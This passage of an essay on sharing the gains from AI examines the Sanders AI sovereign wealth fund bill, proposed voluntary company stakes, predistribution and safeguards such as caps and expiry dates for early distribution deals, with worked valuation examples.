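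Russia was in an unusually severe crisis, so the same policy might have worked better elsewhere. But an AI boom could create similar pressure to sell, because people who had just lost their jobs would need cash while the shares were still cheap. If a share pays $1,000 a year, an owner who wants a 10 percent return and expects the payment to grow by 2 percent a year would value it at about $12,750. A buyer who wants the same return but expects ten years of 25 percent growth, followed by 2 percent, could pay up to $67,000. The owner might accept $15,000 and, if the buyer's forecast proved right, lose much larger payments for decades.

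Growiec and colleagues would prevent this by making the shares impossible to sell. Owners then can't sell them in an emergency and may borrow against the dividends on bad terms. A common fund avoids the problem because individuals have nothing to sell, but it gives politicians control of the assets. Alaska's experience suggests such a fund can work if a constitution protects the principal, although the state still cut the yearly payments. For people with few savings, a fund like that seems safer than individual vouchers, at least in a country whose constitution is hard to change.

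### The Sanders bill

The leading American proposal for public ownership is Sanders's bill for a one-time tax on AI companies' stock. Sanders argues that the public should own part of the result because AI companies trained their models on humanity's collective work. Companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales would transfer half their equity to a public fund, according to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The money would go to direct payments and needs such as education, health care and housing, Roll Call reported in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

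The tax would also apply to new companies once they reached the $200 million threshold, so the public would share in their growth. But the threshold would give a founder whose company has $199 million in sales a strong reason to stop growing or to split the business in two.

Seven commissioners would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI within 90 days. Companies that moved abroad would still owe the tax if they kept their American management or most of the same shareholders. Critics quoted by The Center Square nevertheless expect the tax to drive AI work offshore and put American companies at a disadvantage.

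The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. With $7 trillion in shares, that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person if it all went to direct payments. Many AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund might have to sell shares. If it sold 5 percent of its holdings every year, its stake would fall from 50 to about 30 percent in ten years, even if the companies issued no new shares. The yearly payment per person would still rise to about $5,700 by then if share prices grew by 25 percent a year, but it would fall to about $750 if they grew by 2 percent.

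If the shares lost value, the fund would lose as much per share as any other owner, and people's payments would shrink. According to the summary, the companies would bear the losses instead of the government, but this is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

The bill, S. 4825, has not become law. If it passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027, but the bill lapses then, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. President Trump could still veto it.

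### Voluntary stakes

AI companies have suggested public ownership too, on a smaller scale. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, including people who own no investments. OpenAI might donate some of its own shares to start the fund, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. By July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading AI company give up 5 percent of its equity, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. If the 5 percent stake covered the same companies as the Sanders bill and the fund paid out at the same rate, each American would get about $100 in the first year.

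The Trump administration has also discussed voluntary stakes. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that officials considered putting AI shares into a national wealth fund or into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. The accounts would be close to universal basic capital, though only for the young. Vice President JD Vance said Trump supported a public stake but preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. The Congressional Research Service noted that the White House had published no details as of July.

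A company that gives shares voluntarily has less reason to sue to get them back, and the gift doesn't make investors fear a second levy as a compulsory transfer does. But the company may expect something in return. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that Altman is seeking Trump's friendship or government contracts. These are guesses about motives, but the government would have a conflict of interest whatever the companies intend. Axios calculated that even a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. A stake that size would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow, which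 would help protect the public's shares but also mean that strict safety rules cost the government money. The Sanders bill would create the same conflict on a larger scale, although its commissioners would have a duty to promote public safety and fair competition.

### Acting before the incomes form

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue that most schemes start too late. They mainly criticize the Windfall Clause, which takes effect only after a company has become extraordinarily rich. By then, the company might be able to overturn or ignore the contract. They would rather prevent such concentration of wealth by spreading AI's benefits earlier. Their suggestions include wider ownership of AI companies, shared computing power, internet access for the more than a billion people without it, and tools that help workers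 instead of replacing them.

They also say that a company with profits equal to 10 percent of world output would donate only about 1.81 percent of those profits under the clause's sample rates. This looks like a slip, because the sample rates give 1.81 percent of *world output*, or about 18 percent of the company's profits. With world output at $120 trillion, the company would donate about $2.2 trillion a year, roughly ten times what they suggest.

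Their argument about timing doesn't depend on that figure. They note that the Bell telephone system's revenue peaked at about 0.4 percent of world output, and the American government broke it up. They expect governments to split, regulate or nationalise an AI company long before its profits reached 1 percent of world output. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that such a company could escape its obligations, since a government strong enough to break up a company could probably also tax it. But a contract that pays only when profits are extreme would do badly whether governments intervened or the company escaped its obligations.

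Huang and Manning accept that redistribution may also be necessary, and that some of their measures could temporarily slow growth. Training and better tools help people only while employers still need their work. If AI takes over nearly all of that work, wider ownership is the only measure on their list that would continue to provide income.

### Should the terms last at all?

People agree more easily on how to share a gain before they know who will get it. Suppose a worker and a shareholder both think there is an even chance of an AI boom. Each will have 100 if there is no boom. In a boom, the worker will lose her job and have 20, while the shareholder will have 500. They agree that she will pay him 20 if there is no boom and he will pay her 60 if there is.

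If both care about proportional changes in their wealth, both gain. The worker now has 80 in either case, while her original gamble was worth only as much to her as a guaranteed 45. The gamble's value to the shareholder rises from about 224 to 230, because the payment he receives in ordinary times matters more to him than the money he gives up in a boom. Once the boom has started, he has no selfish reason to sign. Forethought compares such deals to insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck the house.

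The law may not enforce a promise of future gains. In most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, though a shareholder could safely promise shares he already owns.

The case against fixing terms early is that people may not understand what they are giving up. They might later see that agreeing was foolish even given what they knew at the time. Regret over losing would not by itself show this, because both parties to a fair bet know that one of them will lose. Mistakes would also be harder to repair than they are today, because a person whose labour had lost its value could not earn the money back.

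Early terms can also bind people who never agreed to them. Forethought's argument is strongest for voluntary deals that leave everyone else unharmed, and laws rarely meet that description. The Sanders bill would take half of companies that nobody has founded yet, and SK hynix's shareholders are already fighting a bonus deal that they didn't sign. But waiting also binds people, because if nobody settles the terms before a boom, later generations inherit whatever ownership the boom produced, and the owners will be in a strong position to defend it.

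Forethought's proposed safeguards would keep some of the benefits of early agreement. Courts can already cancel a contract signed under duress or because of certain mistakes, but not for poor judgement alone. Forethought suggests wider grounds, and would let the parties agree that a future AI model could void a deal it judged to have been badly conceived when they signed. Such a rule would need tight limits in a redistribution agreement. Any payer facing an enormous bill will say that nobody could have foreseen it, so a rule that treats surprise as a mistake would release payers exactly when the windfall arrives. The parties would also have to choose the model, which would create a conflict of interest if the payer had built it.

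A cap on what people can pledge is simpler. Forethought gives the example of letting each person commit no more than 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources, so that even a terrible decision leaves them with most of it. Under a similar cap, the worker could promise the shareholder at most 10 in ordinary times, and the shareholder might promise her 40 in a boom. Her position would then be worth as much to her as a guaranteed 73, compared with 80 under the original deal and 45 with no deal. The cap preserves most of the benefit here because the first part of the insurance helps her most. A cap would suit private deals better than public ones, since a national fund limited to a small share of AI's gains might achieve very little.

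An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but it can also push the parties to compete for bargaining power before the next round. Much depends on what happens if they reach no new agreement in time. Stalling benefits the payer if payments stop, or whichever side the old terms favour if those terms continue. The parties could instead agree that the payer will keep paying at the old rate into an account that neither side can touch until they settle. The payer would then save no cash by delaying and the recipients would receive none, so both would have a reason to reach a deal.
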